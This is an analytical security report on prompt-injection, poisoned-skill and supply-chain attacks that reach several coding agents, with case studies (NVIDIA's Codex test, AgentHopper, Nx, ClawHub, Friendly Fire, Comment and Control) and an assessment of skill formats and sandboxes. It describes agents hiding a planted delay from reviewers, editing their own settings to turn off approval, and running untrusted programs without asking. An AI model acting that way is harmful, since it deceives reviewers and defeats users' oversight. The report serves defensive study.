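An attacker may also want a payload to stay inactive everywhere except on its target. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of this by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The team built a small program in the Go language that depended on a malicious library. When the program called the library, it checked for an environment variable (a named value available to running programs) that identified a Codex environment. The library always did its normal job, but it wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project only if it found the variable.

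The developer had asked Codex only to change a greeting. The planted file directed Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave it out of the description of the change. Codex complied, and also added a code comment meant to stop other AI systems from mentioning the delay when they summarised the pull request.

This check makes the payload harder to detect but limits it to fewer agents. A developer who tries the library on a laptop never sees the instruction file, and neither does a security team that tests it with Claude Code. A clean result on another agent is therefore no evidence that the agent would resist the text. The check is also reliable because ordinary code performs it before any model is involved.

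NVIDIA reported the attack on 1 July 2025 and OpenAI closed the matter on 19 August, according to Blockchain News. As NVIDIA summarizes it, OpenAI concluded that the attack does not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency.

OpenAI is largely right about the attacker's access. The library was already running code inside the environment, as NVIDIA itself stresses, so it could have altered source files or read any secrets there without an agent's help.

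The argument is less convincing about what happens afterwards. An agent can fit a harmful change to code the attacker has never seen and submit it with a misleading description, so the change is more likely to get past a reviewer than a crude edit by the library. Daniel Vaughan's *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) adds that the contents of AGENTS.md survive when the harness compresses a long conversation, and that these files are rarely scrutinized as closely as build configuration. If a developer committed the planted file, it could outlast the malicious library and reach colleagues who use other agents. NVIDIA's test didn't demonstrate this, since the file was never committed. OpenAI had reason not to treat the report as a separate flaw in Codex, but it understated what an agent adds to an attack on reviewed code.

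### One file with a branch for each agent

Security researcher Johann Rehberger tried to reach several agents with one payload. *AgentHopper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a demonstration virus that grew out of a series of vulnerabilities he had reported. The virus's payload contained conditional instructions for four agents, with a different way of running the attacker's program on each. The vendors had patched all four vulnerabilities before he published the post.

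| Agent | Weakness that its branch used |
|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | The agent could edit its settings to turn off approval |
| Amp | The agent could add a fake MCP server to its configuration |
| Amazon Q Developer | A permitted file-search command could also run other programs |
| AWS Kiro | The agent could edit its configuration to allow every shell command |

Once running, the program looked for Git repositories on the machine, inserted the payload at the top of source files and pushed the changes to GitHub. Another developer who pulled the infected code might use a different agent, which would follow the payload's instructions for that agent and spread the payload further. Rehberger added a safety switch that asked for his approval before infecting each repository.

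AgentHopper confirms that one unchanged file can carry working attacks for several products, but it is weak evidence that an attack on one agent works on another, because Rehberger found a separate vulnerability for each. Three of the four branches relied on an agent's ability to change its own configuration, the same weakness that Forever exploited a year later. Rehberger argued in a December 2025 talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, reported in heise online's *39C3*, that the fundamental problem remained even though vendors had fixed many individual flaws.

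The branches work because a model's system prompt often contains information about its product or user. Rehberger had earlier used the same idea against Microsoft Copilot, with emails that gave different instructions for different recipients. This selection is probably less reliable than NVIDIA's check because the model has to identify itself correctly and then follow only the matching branch.

The gain in reach depends on which agents the victims use. If sᵢ is the share of users on agent i and pᵢ is the payload's success rate there, then:

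overall success rate = Σ sᵢpᵢ

Suppose, with invented figures, that a repository's users are split 50%, 30% and 20% among three agents. A payload that works 60% of the time on the first agent and never on the others succeeds against 30% of users. A file with three branches, one for each agent, that each work 45% of the time succeeds against 45% of users, even though it does worse on the original target. A patch to one agent would also leave the other two branches working.

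Including separate branches for different agents makes the payload harder to conceal. Every reader of the file can see every branch, and instructions for several rival products look strange in ordinary project guidance. A model may become suspicious because of a branch meant for another agent. One warning can expose the file to everyone, so even a small increase in the chance of a warning matters over many sessions. If each session has an independent 1% chance of producing a warning, the file has a 37% chance of lasting 100 sessions unnoticed. At 3% per session, that chance falls to 5%.

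Giving each agent a separate file avoids part of this problem. The Miasma toolkit, which Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes, targets fifteen agents, thirteen through hooks (commands that a harness runs automatically at set points) and two through configuration files. Each harness's loading rules determine which file it uses, so no model has to read instructions meant for another agent. But a reviewer has more unexpected files to notice, and in the attack Vaughan describes, they all lead to the same script.

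## Which real attacks and disclosures have affected several agents at once?

Since August 2025, criminals have targeted users of several coding agents at once, mainly through poisoned packages and skills. Researchers have also shown that a single set of files can hijack agents from competing companies. Only the criminal cases provide evidence of victims, and they don't show that the same payload works on different agents. For example, the planted AGENTS.md that Forever found in a customer's Downloads folder was a real attack, but it targeted only Codex.

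### The Nx compromise

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool, on npm. Nx had 4.6 million weekly downloads, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). The malicious versions stayed available for just over five hours, according to the security company StepSecurity (2025).

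Installing one of these versions ran a script that tried to steal access tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. According to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, the script also checked for the command-line tools for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It ran any it found with their permission checks switched off and prompted them to search the disk for sensitive files. The malware then posted the stolen data in public repositories under the victim's GitHub account. The security company Snyk names the same three tools, so the claim that the malware prompted several agents is well supported.

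The Nx malware prompted the agents directly, so this was not indirect prompt injection. A poisoned instruction file takes effect only when a user starts an agent in the right folder. The Nx malware was already running with the user's permissions, so it could start the agent, write the request and choose the approval mode itself. That guaranteed delivery of the payload and removed the approval prompts that might have stopped the action. The main remaining obstacle was that the model might refuse. *s1ngularity*, a personal blog post by kfchou, reports that some tools refused the request but many carried it out.

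The Nx attack is weak evidence of transfer between agents. The attackers needed a different option to switch off each product's checks. Socket researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2025) said the prompt in the main Nx package also differed from the one in related packages. The script also stole credentials with its own code, so the number of victims doesn't show how often an agent helped.

CyberInsider reports that GitHub began disabling the repositories of stolen data at 09:00 UTC on 27 August. By then some tokens had leaked, and attackers later used them to make victims' private repositories public. kfchou traces the original breach to a GitHub workflow that mishandled pull request titles, an ordinary software flaw that didn't involve a language model.

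### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In late January 2026, attackers began uploading malicious skills to ClawHub in bulk. OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages, counted 28 between 27 and 29 January, which targeted users of Claude Code and of OpenClaw, a personal assistant then called Moltbot. It counted another 386 by 2 February. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and installed software that steals data from Macs and Windows machines. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills it found on ClawHub and judged 341 to be malicious, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. The two companies' counts probably overlap.

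Snyk (2026) published a broader study, ToxicSkills, on 5 February. It scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious. Eight of these were still available on ClawHub at the time. The study also found 1,467 skills with at least one security weakness, such as careless handling of passwords, which are mislabelled as malicious payloads in the article's headline. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technical Report* that the 76 malicious skills include copies republished under a new name or account. They didn't have time to check every skill that their scanner flagged, so the true number may be higher.

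The same attackers may have used a second registry, skills.sh, but the evidence is weak. *AST10 — Cross-Platform Reuse*, an entry in the security organisation OWASP's list of risks from skills, states that ToxicSkills confirmed this for two accounts. Snyk's reports place those accounts only on ClawHub. All 76 confirmed skills came from a historical copy of ClawHub, and Snyk scanned only the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, where it found no critical problems. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues warn in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* that they never scanned all of skills.sh. OWASP's claim could still be true, since it is easy to upload the same folder to both registries. Snyk did find four malicious skills that were in a GitHub repository but not on ClawHub.

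All 76 confirmed skills contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. In one common design, the setup instructions include a step for the agent to download and install a program, which any agent with a shell can do. If the user runs the malicious step instead, the choice of agent hardly matters. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found two skills that an account published in May 2026 for users of a financial charting service. Both contained a malicious prerequisite that kept the skill from working until the user dealt with it.

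Information about victims is limited. One skill posed as ClawHub's management tool, and a variant of it had nearly 100 installations when Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* appeared. An installation doesn't prove a theft, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate download counts. The figure also combines all agents, so it doesn't indicate whether the skill was more dangerous on one than on another.

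Several coding agents encountered the same injected text in jqwik, a testing tool for Java. In May 2026, its maintainer added an undisclosed instruction for coding agents to delete the tests and code associated with the tool. According to AI Now Institute, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. AI Now doesn't name the other agents or report that anyone lost code. The case suggests that a crude payload can work on some agents and fail on others, even when all of them can read it.

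### The same files on two agents

Snyk has also built a demonstration skill, toxicskills-goof, which is disguised as a skill from the web-hosting company Vercel. According to OWASP, the same malicious SKILL.md works on both Gemini CLI and OpenClaw. That would be verbatim transfer between two harnesses, as expected from their shared skill format, but OWASP doesn't say how often the attack succeeds or on which models and versions.

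AI Now's Friendly Fire demonstration from July 2026 is much better documented. In this attack, a README note recommended a script as a routine security check. The researchers worked on a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up geographic locations, and added a harmless source file as a decoy to make the script's hidden malicious program look legitimate. The library's own code never called the script or the program, so using geopy normally would not have triggered the attack.

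The user asked the agent to test the library's security. The agent explored the folder, found the note and inspected the script. It then examined the malicious program and the decoy file, decided the program was safe, and ran the script without asking the user. In some runs it started the program directly instead. Either way, the attacker's code ran on the machine or container that hosted the agent.

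The researchers added the decoy because they expected Claude Code to distrust the program. The same altered library also worked on Codex, so the payload transferred verbatim.

In some runs, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files weren't in the official library, and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code. Both still ran the program, which suggests that noticing something suspicious about a file doesn't reliably stop a model from running it. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injections, neither found them.

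The researchers report that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they don't say how many attempts they made or how many failed. They also think it would probably work on other companies' agents, which they had not tested. Variants that used instruction files instead of the README also succeeded, though these count as adaptations.

AI Now says that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's disclosure policy covers this kind of attack, but it informed both companies anyway. It believes that changes to the models can't remove the underlying weakness. Friendly Fire supports a narrower conclusion, that the automatic approval systems in these versions could misjudge a hostile program. The public copy of the demonstration replaces the malicious program with a harmless one.

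### One method against three GitHub agents

Many projects run coding agents through GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when someone opens a pull request or comments on an issue (a bug report or request). These agents read text from strangers and often have access to the project's credentials. In April 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack he named Comment and Control, which affected three of these agents. His account appears in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

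Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University used GitHub itself both to deliver the instructions and to collect the stolen credentials:

| Agent | Where the instructions were | Where the credentials appeared | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Comment on the pull request | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title of an issue and comments on it | Public comment on the issue | $1,337 |
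| GitHub Copilot Agent | Invisible text in an issue | File in a new pull request | $500 |

With Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the attack could start without any action by the project's maintainers. With Copilot, a maintainer first had to assign the issue to the agent, but would see only an innocent request because GitHub's normal view hides the injected text. Copilot also filtered credentials out of its commands, scanned its changes for secrets and restricted its network access, but Guan got past all three protections. The network restriction didn't help because Copilot has to send its work to GitHub, where the attacker could collect the stolen credentials.

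Guan describes the result as a single prompt injection pattern across three agents. Each attack followed the same sequence and aimed to steal the same sort of credentials, which comes closer to adapted transfer. It was not verbatim transfer, because the instructions and carriers differed each time. Exposure also depends on a project's settings, since GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs started by pull requests from outsiders' forks, but some projects override this.

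The companies' fixes were narrow. Anthropic rated the flaw critical (9.4 out of 10) but blocked only one command and said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google added warnings to Gemini's system prompt, according to an update in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. GitHub called the problem a known limitation and was looking for ways to restrict it further. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Claude Code would still work in principle with a new payload, but he hadn't tried a full attack on the fixed version.

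*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same weakness on a much larger scale. Its program, JAW, examined 112,568 GitHub workflows. For each, it worked out what an outsider could write to start an agent, where that text would appear in the prompt, and which tools the agent could use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a payload and revised it after each failure. The researchers ran these attacks on private copies of the workflows with fake credentials.

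JAW hijacked 4,174 workflows, or 3.7% of those examined. The hijacked workflows used agents including Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Qwen Code and OpenCode. Many of the other workflows presumably didn't use an agent, so the rate among workflows with agents is probably higher. Google, Anthropic, GitHub and Snowflake have paid rewards for the findings.

The experiments also suggest that the payloads had to differ partly because each had to get past the restrictions on a particular agent's tools. Fendley and colleagues tested versions of JAW on nine combinations of workflow and model, with up to ten rounds of revision. The full program succeeded on all nine. It failed on four without its analysis of the agent's tools, and on eight without any of its three analyses. AutoDAN-Turbo, a more general attack method, got Gemini 2.5 Flash to attempt a dangerous action after an average of 1.3 rounds,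 but never got past the restrictions on Gemini's tools. JAW got past them in six rounds.

Restrictions on agents' tools vary widely. In the configurations that *GitInject* tested, Claude's workflow for sorting issues had unrestricted tools, while Gemini's assistant could use only five simple shell commands. A payload written for Claude's workflow could therefore require an action that Gemini's assistant can't perform. *GitInject* didn't measure this directly, because it fitted a payload to each workflow and never moved one unchanged to another.

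### Flaws in the software around the model

Some disclosed attacks combine prompt injection with weaknesses in the code editor. In December 2025, security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a collection of more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI code editors and extensions, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Roo Code. In a typical attack, injected text made the agent change a file, and an existing feature of the editor then caused the harm. For example, the editor might automatically contact a web address in that file, leaking data. Several of these products are built on Visual Studio Code, so they can share a weakness even if their models and instruction files differ.

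Other flaws are in the harness's own safety checks. Before an agent runs a shell command, its harness may examine which programs the command would start. If the check misses one, a forbidden program can run alongside a permitted one. *BadVibes* (2026), a Black Hat conference presentation, lists at least 21 command-injection flaws across at least eleven products, including four each in Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro, three in Cursor, two in Gemini CLI and one in Codex. In one Gemini CLI example, the check recognised the harmless first part of a Windows PowerShell command but missed the program the second part would launch.

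An attacker may still need prompt injection to make the model propose such a command. But no one has to approve the command, and the vendor can fix the check without changing the model. The counts depend partly on how closely the researchers examined each product, so they don't rank the products by safety. They show that competing companies have made similar programming mistakes, though a single attack would not necessarily exploit those mistakes in every product.

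Weak update checks can let malicious code spread without any persuasion. Red Hat (2026) notes that updates to Claude Code plug-ins, which can contain skills and other components, aren't pinned to a fixed version or a content hash (a fingerprint that shows whether files have changed). A user who reinstalls a plug-in gets whatever is currently in its repository, so an attacker who slips in one malicious change can reach users who trusted an earlier version. Red Hat's analysis covers only Claude Code, so it doesn't show that other agents have the same weakness.

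### The cases compared

"Unchanged" in the table means that the same payload reached more than one agent, whether or not it succeeded on all of them.

| Date | Case | Carrier | Agents affected | Unchanged? | Evidence of victims | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Nx, attack in use | Installation script in an npm package | Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Amazon Q | Not entirely; prompts differed between packages and options between agents | Stolen data in victims' GitHub accounts | Nx removed the bad versions; GitHub disabled known repositories |
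| December 2025 | IDEsaster, demonstrations | Project files and other text | Cursor, Copilot, Roo Code and others | No; attacks depended on each editor's features | None reported | Patches for some products |
| January to May 2026 | ClawHub skills, attacks in use | Skills | Aimed at Claude Code and OpenClaw users, among others | Yes, where users of different agents installed the same skill | Nearly 100 installations of one skill | ClawHub removed many skills, but eight of Snyk's 76 remained in February |
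| By March 2026 | toxicskills-goof, demonstration | Skill | Gemini CLI, OpenClaw | Yes, according to OWASP | None; demonstration only | None reported |
| April 2026 | Comment and Control, demonstration | Pull requests, issues and comments | Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Copilot | No | None reported | Partial changes by Anthropic and Google; GitHub still exploring restrictions |
| May 2026 | jqwik, planted by its maintainer | Software library | Several unnamed agents; Claude Code stopped it | Yes | None reported | None reported |
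| 2026 | BadVibes, software flaws | Shell commands | At least eleven products | No; flaws differed between products | None reported | Vary by product |
| July 2026 | Friendly Fire, demonstration | README and added files | Claude Code, Codex | Yes | None; demonstration only | None reported |

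## Can shared file standards carry security information between agents?

When someone copies a skill folder from one agent to another, the instructions usually still work, but the limits and warnings attached to the skill may not. For example, one agent may let a skill declare which network addresses it needs, while another has no field for this and loads the skill without the restriction. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) calls this risk "Cross-Platform Reuse" (AST10) and rates its severity as medium.

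Agent Skills is already a common skill format, so OWASP is only partly right to blame the lack of a universal one. The format defines how to describe what a skill does, but not how to state what it must not do. OWASP's sample of a secure skill for Claude Code is a JSON file with settings that require a signature and a sandbox. The Agent Skills specification requires a Markdown file with a header in YAML, a plain-text data format, and defines neither setting, so a product that followed it would have no reason to act on the sample.

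### One skill before and after a move

Suppose a skill deletes old records from a company's archive through a web service. Its author wrote it in a format OWASP has proposed, with one permitted network address and the highest of four risk labels. The table shows what remains of the skill on two other agents. One has an on/off setting for network access but no risk labels, and the other supports only the six header fields of Agent Skills.

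| Part of the skill | Original | Agent with an on/off network setting | Agent with the six standard fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Delete records older than seven years | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Network access | api.example.com; all other addresses denied | On, so any address | No limit from the skill |
| Risk label | L3 (destructive) | Dropped | Dropped, or kept as text in the metadata field |

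Anyone converting the skill to the on/off setting must choose between too much network access and none. They will probably turn the network on, because the skill would break without it. OWASP offers a browser tool that compares two versions of a skill's header and highlights this kind of change.

Suppose that a poisoned file misleads the agent into uploading the archive's password to a stranger's server. If the original agent enforces the list of permitted addresses, the upload fails. On the other two agents it succeeds, unless the user's own settings block it. All three may be equally likely to read the payload and act on it, but the action is more likely to cause harm on the other two. Losing the risk label matters earlier, at installation, because a company that requires a person to approve every L3 skill would have nothing to trigger that check.

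The metadata field of Agent Skills could preserve some of this information. It maps text keys to text values, so it could hold the label "L3", but a structured list of permissions would have to be packed into a single string. Products may use the field to store extra properties, but they are not required to read it.

OWASP doesn't show how often skills lose protections in this way. Its evidence for AST10 consists of the doubtful claim about attackers on two registries, Snyk's toxicskills-goof demonstration and the absence of a universal format. None of these shows a skill losing a limit it had. OWASP's example of a move starts at OpenClaw, but OWASP says elsewhere in the same document that OpenClaw runs skills without per-skill limits by default, so a skill that leaves OpenClaw under those settings has little protection to lose.

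### OWASP's proposed fields

OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0* defines a manifest, a list of fields that describe a skill and its security properties. Each field has an effect only if software acts on it. OWASP explains what the fields are for but mostly doesn't specify what should enforce them, so the third column below lists the software best placed to do so.

| Field | Content | Who must enforce it | If the receiving agent ignores it |
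|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Files, network addresses, shell access and tools the skill may use | The harness for its own tools; a sandbox for scripts | The skill gets whatever access the user's settings allow |
| Protected files | Files the skill may not change, such as AGENTS.md | The harness and the sandbox | The skill can plant instructions that later sessions load |
| Risk tier | A label from L0 (safe) to L3 (destructive) | The installer, or a company's approval process | A destructive skill gets no extra review |
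| Content hash | A fingerprint of the complete skill package | The installer, and the harness at each loading | An altered copy loads normally |
| Signature | Proof that the holder of a key approved the manifest | The installer, with a key it already trusts | A copy from anyone loads normally |
| Scan record | The scanner's name, the date and the result | The registry or installer, by checking with the scanner | A failed or outdated scan blocks nothing |

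Enforced permissions can work even when a skill's author lies. If an agent enforces a manifest that forbids network access, a script that tries to send data out will fail. An attacker then has to request the access openly, where a reviewer may notice, or do without it. A risk tier does not offer this protection, because an attacker can label a destructive skill L0. OWASP warns about understated permissions and false risk tiers in its Top 10, and recommends enforcing permissions while a skill runs as well as declaring them.

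Two agents could still enforce the same manifest differently, because the format leaves important details open. OWASP's sample forbids shell access but requires curl and jq, which agents normally run through a shell. One agent might refuse to load the skill, while another might let both programs run. The sample protects AGENTS.md but not CLAUDE.md, even though it lists Claude Code as compatible. The format also doesn't specify which limits apply when two skills are active at once. Text from both may be in the model's context, and the harness can't easily determine which one prompted a command.

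The content hash has a similar gap. It is meant to cover the complete skill package, but the manifest's layout suggests that it is the header of SKILL.md. If so, the hash is inside the package and can't cover itself. Agents would have to agree on what to leave out of the hash, or they would compute different hashes for the same skill.

The scan record comes with the skill, so it is only the author's claim until someone checks it with the scanner. Registries currently keep their own records. skills.sh's *Security Audit* (2026) lists a medium risk level and an analysis date for one design skill, and ClawHub's *Stitch Design Agent* shows findings from NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner. A skill's author can't easily alter those pages, but the results aren't included when someone copies the skill's folder. A scanner company could solve both problems by signing its result together with the skill's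 hash, so any agent could verify it.

### Current status

The format is still a proposal, despite the "v1.0" in its name. The Top 10 that includes it was only at version 0.5 in June 2026, and OWASP classes the project as an incubator. The validation rules list what a compliant manifest "should" contain, and they include a signature only for skills going into production. Neither OWASP document names a vendor that has adopted the format. According to OWASP, employees of AWS and Google have contributed to the project, but that doesn't commit their companies to the format.

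The two shared formats in wide use carry almost no security information. An Agent Skills header can pre-approve tools but not forbid them. It has no field for a risk label, hash, signature or scan record, and even the version number has to go in the metadata. The official validation tool checks the header and naming rules, so a skill can pass without any security check.

AGENTS.md provides even less, because it has no fields. Maintainers can use it to tell agents not to use the network, but nothing outside the model enforces that instruction.

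If a skill included OWASP's fields today, Claude Code would load it without applying the limits, whereas claude.ai would probably reject the upload. Rejection is safer when the unknown field is a security limit. Software that checks website certificates must already reject a certificate if it doesn't recognise an extension marked as critical. The same rule for skills would produce a visible error instead of silently dropping the limits, but it would also stop some harmless skills from loading, which vendors have tried to avoid.

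### What a signature proves

To sign a skill, the publisher computes a hash of its contents and signs the hash with a private key. The user's installer recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. A successful check means nobody has changed the skill since the holder of the private key signed it.

OWASP's sample manifest contains the author's public key, but an attacker who alters the skill can replace both the key and the signature. The installer therefore needs to check the signature against a key from a source it already trusts. It also needs to check the whole folder. OWASP's sample verification code reads only one file, and if that file is SKILL.md, an attacker could change a script without invalidating the signature.

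If those conditions were met, signing would protect users from an altered copy of a well-known skill and from an attacker who had taken over a publisher's registry account but not the private key. It wouldn't protect them from a publisher who was dishonest from the start.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign of this kind, which the security company Zenity Labs found on skills.sh. Attackers uploaded clones of existing skills under similar names. The clones were harmless until they had a good number of installations, and then an update added instructions to steal passwords and keys. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installations in total, though this is not a count of separate users.

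The attackers could have signed every version. Pinning (accepting only a version with a known hash) would have kept the harmless version in place until the user chose to update. The user would then have needed another way to recognise the update as malicious.

### A reviewed skill whose linked page changed

Neither a hash nor a signature helps if the harmful instructions were never in the skill. The security company AIR demonstrated this in a test that its employees Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo described in *The Story of Skills* (22 June 2026). *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) compares their report with the traces the test left on GitHub.

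AIR's skill offered to build a landing page for a brand using Stitch, Google's design tool. The skill's setup section directed the agent to treat Stitch's documentation as authoritative, install anything that was missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author might give the same directions. The problem was that the documentation link used a domain AIR controlled instead of Google's.

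According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub marketplace with around 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram. The skill's link at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, along with those built into skills.sh, examined only the skill folder and marked it safe. Once the skill was in wide use, AIR replaced the linked page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

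AIR counted about 26,000 agents that it reached this way. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* notes that nobody has independently confirmed the figure and that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace. OWASP also lists Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, as a leader of its skills project. The method is better supported than the count, because other researchers have demonstrated the same blind spot and Hoppe found the skill file still on GitHub in September, with no malicious lines.

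The hash, signature and scan record in OWASP's format would have stayed correct during this attack. The network permissions might have helped a little, because AIR would have had to list its own domain there and a reviewer could have compared it with Google's. But the domain contained the product's name, and the skill had a plausible reason to install software, so a reviewer could easily have approved both.

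Skills often depend on outside material. PromptArmor, a security company, found an external package or web address in 52.1% of 1,046,413 skills, though many of these are presumably ordinary libraries or references. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR, using a narrower criterion, found more than 17,800 public add-ons that took instructions from unverified outside sources. Together, these add-ons had 6.7 million installations.

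A link can also become harmful without the skill's author intending it. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) describes sample web addresses that the security company Manifold Security found redirecting Mac users to scams. The addresses appeared in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub.

Publishers could put a copy of the documentation in the skill folder, where the hash would cover it, or record a separate hash for each linked page. But a copy goes out of date, and a recorded hash stops matching after any edit, even a legitimate one. Publishers writing skills for a new tool that changes often have good reason to link to the live page. Scanners can at least flag such links. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list instruction files loaded from untrusted repositories among the risks to look for.

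### Does a common format help attackers or defenders more?

A common skill format lets an attacker reach users of many agents with one folder and no conversion. Registries can widen that reach. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes FakeGit, a campaign of roughly 7,600 malicious repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. The security company Island found over 600 listings for the campaign's repositories on public registries. Some registries had copied the attacker's README, including the link to the malware. Registries can copy a README without a common skill format, so FakeGit is only weak evidence against standardisation.

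Defenders can also build one tool for many agents. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) reports that the security company ESET increased the number of skills it had scanned from 60,000 to almost 900,000 between March and May 2026, which shows that one company can examine skills on a very large scale. The number it judged malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, but their share of all scanned skills fell from about 1% to 0.3%, so the higher count doesn't show that skills became more dangerous.

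Incident reports can also be useful to several registries. Island published a list of FakeGit repositories and file hashes, which any registry could compare with its own listings. OWASP recommends that registries share such information routinely, since otherwise each may discover the same campaign separately.

Revocation, which disables a skill after people have installed it, is much less developed. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but users still had to delete installed copies themselves. If all agents computed the same hash for a skill, they could check it against one public list before loading the skill, but an attacker could evade the list by changing a single character in the skill. Revoking the publisher's signing key would be harder to evade, though the attacker could still open a new account with a new key.

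The balance depends on how many agents a malicious skill reaches and how long it stays active on each. If nᵢ is the number of times a day that people run the skill on agent i, pᵢ is its success rate there and tᵢ is the number of days before it stops running, then:

successful attacks = Σ nᵢpᵢtᵢ

Suppose people run a malicious skill 100 times a day on one agent, it succeeds 20% of the time, and it stays active for 30 days. These invented figures give 600 successful attacks. If a common format lets the skill run on three more agents with the same figures, the total rises to 2,400. Shared scanning and revocation would then have to cut the active period to 7.5 days to bring the total back to 600.

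The common format probably helps attackers more than defenders at present. Attackers benefit as soon as several agents support it, whereas revocation and signing depend on fields that Agent Skills and AGENTS.md don't have. Abandoning the format would achieve little, because attackers can rename a file or supply a separate one for each agent. Adding those fields and requiring agents to enforce them would protect users better.

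Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md in September 2026, and this change could be used to measure how much attackers gain from a shared file. Companies that monitor agents could compare how often malicious project files affected Claude Code users before and after the change, using Codex users as a comparison group because Codex already read AGENTS.md. They would also need to count attacks through CLAUDE.md. If those became rarer as attacks through AGENTS.md became more common, the shared file would have saved attackers some work without giving them many more victims.

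Measuring how much defenders gain would require different records, showing how long a skill stays available on other registries after one registry removes it and what share of installed copies stop running.

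## What do sandboxes and approval rules stop, whichever agent is running?

Signatures and scans can keep a malicious file away from an agent. Approval rules and sandboxes apply later, after the agent has read the file and its model has complied with the instructions in it. They lower the third probability, the chance that the resulting action causes the intended harm. If that chance is zero for a particular action, the action can't cause that harm no matter how many agents load the file or how often their models comply.

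### Why deceiving the model doesn't remove the limits

When a harness runs a command in a sandbox, the operating system attaches limits to the new process and checks each attempt to open a file or a network connection against them. The check doesn't depend on the prompt, so an upload gets the same result whether the request came from the user or a poisoned README. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code's permission rules, which are applied to a command's text before it runs. The sandbox restricts the running process, so it still works if a permitted command does more than its name suggests. *Sandboxing*, from the Zed code editor's documentation, also notes that the protection doesn't rely on the agent following instructions.

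A sandbox's limits also cover any process that the command starts. This would help against the poisoned test files that Zhu and colleagues used, where the agent runs an ordinary test program that loads the malicious code. An approval prompt would show only the test command, but the sandbox would also restrict the malicious code.

Claude Code's sandbox blocks direct network access. On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a separate network environment with no outside connection, and on macOS the built-in Seatbelt framework blocks most connections. Commands can still reach the network through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox, which checks each requested hostname against lists of permitted and forbidden domains.

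File limits are much stricter for writing than for reading. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only to the working directory, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but it can read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. To protect credentials, the user has to list them. On Linux, an experimental setting also lets Claude Code give a command a placeholder instead of a real credential. The proxy substitutes the real one in requests to approved hosts, so a script that stole the placeholder would have nothing usable. Cursor's sandbox also leaves the user's folder of SSH keys, which give access to other machines, readable by default, according to its *sandbox.json reference*.

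Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its own tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, and local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. A sandbox setting that hides a password file from shell commands therefore doesn't stop the Read tool from opening it. A permission rule that forbids reading the file blocks both, because Claude Code also applies such rules when it builds the sandbox. The settings change in Forever's attack on Claude Code could also go through the editing tool, where only permission rules could stop it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or the company's separate sandbox runtime before letting it work unattended without permission checks.

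### Protection for one agent's files but not another's

A command that can edit an agent's settings or skills can influence later sessions, which may run with fewer restrictions. Vendors therefore protect some files in folders that sandboxed commands can otherwise change. Claude Code protects its settings, skills, hooks and MCP configuration. Codex protects .git and, where they already exist, the .agents and .codex folders, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Cursor protects its JSON settings files but leaves its rules and skills folders writable.

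These lists have gaps where two agents share a project. Claude Code's list doesn't include .agents/skills/, and Codex's doesn't include .claude/. Cursor's covers JSON files in .claude/ but not the Markdown files that contain skills. A script running in Claude Code's sandbox could therefore rewrite a skill that Codex loads later, and a script in Codex's sandbox could do the same to a Claude Code skill. This is an inference from the documented lists, not a test result. Ning and colleagues' benchmark does include scripts that rewrite a skill in several agents' folders at once. A user can close the gap in Claude Code by adding the other agents' folders to its list of paths that commands may not change.

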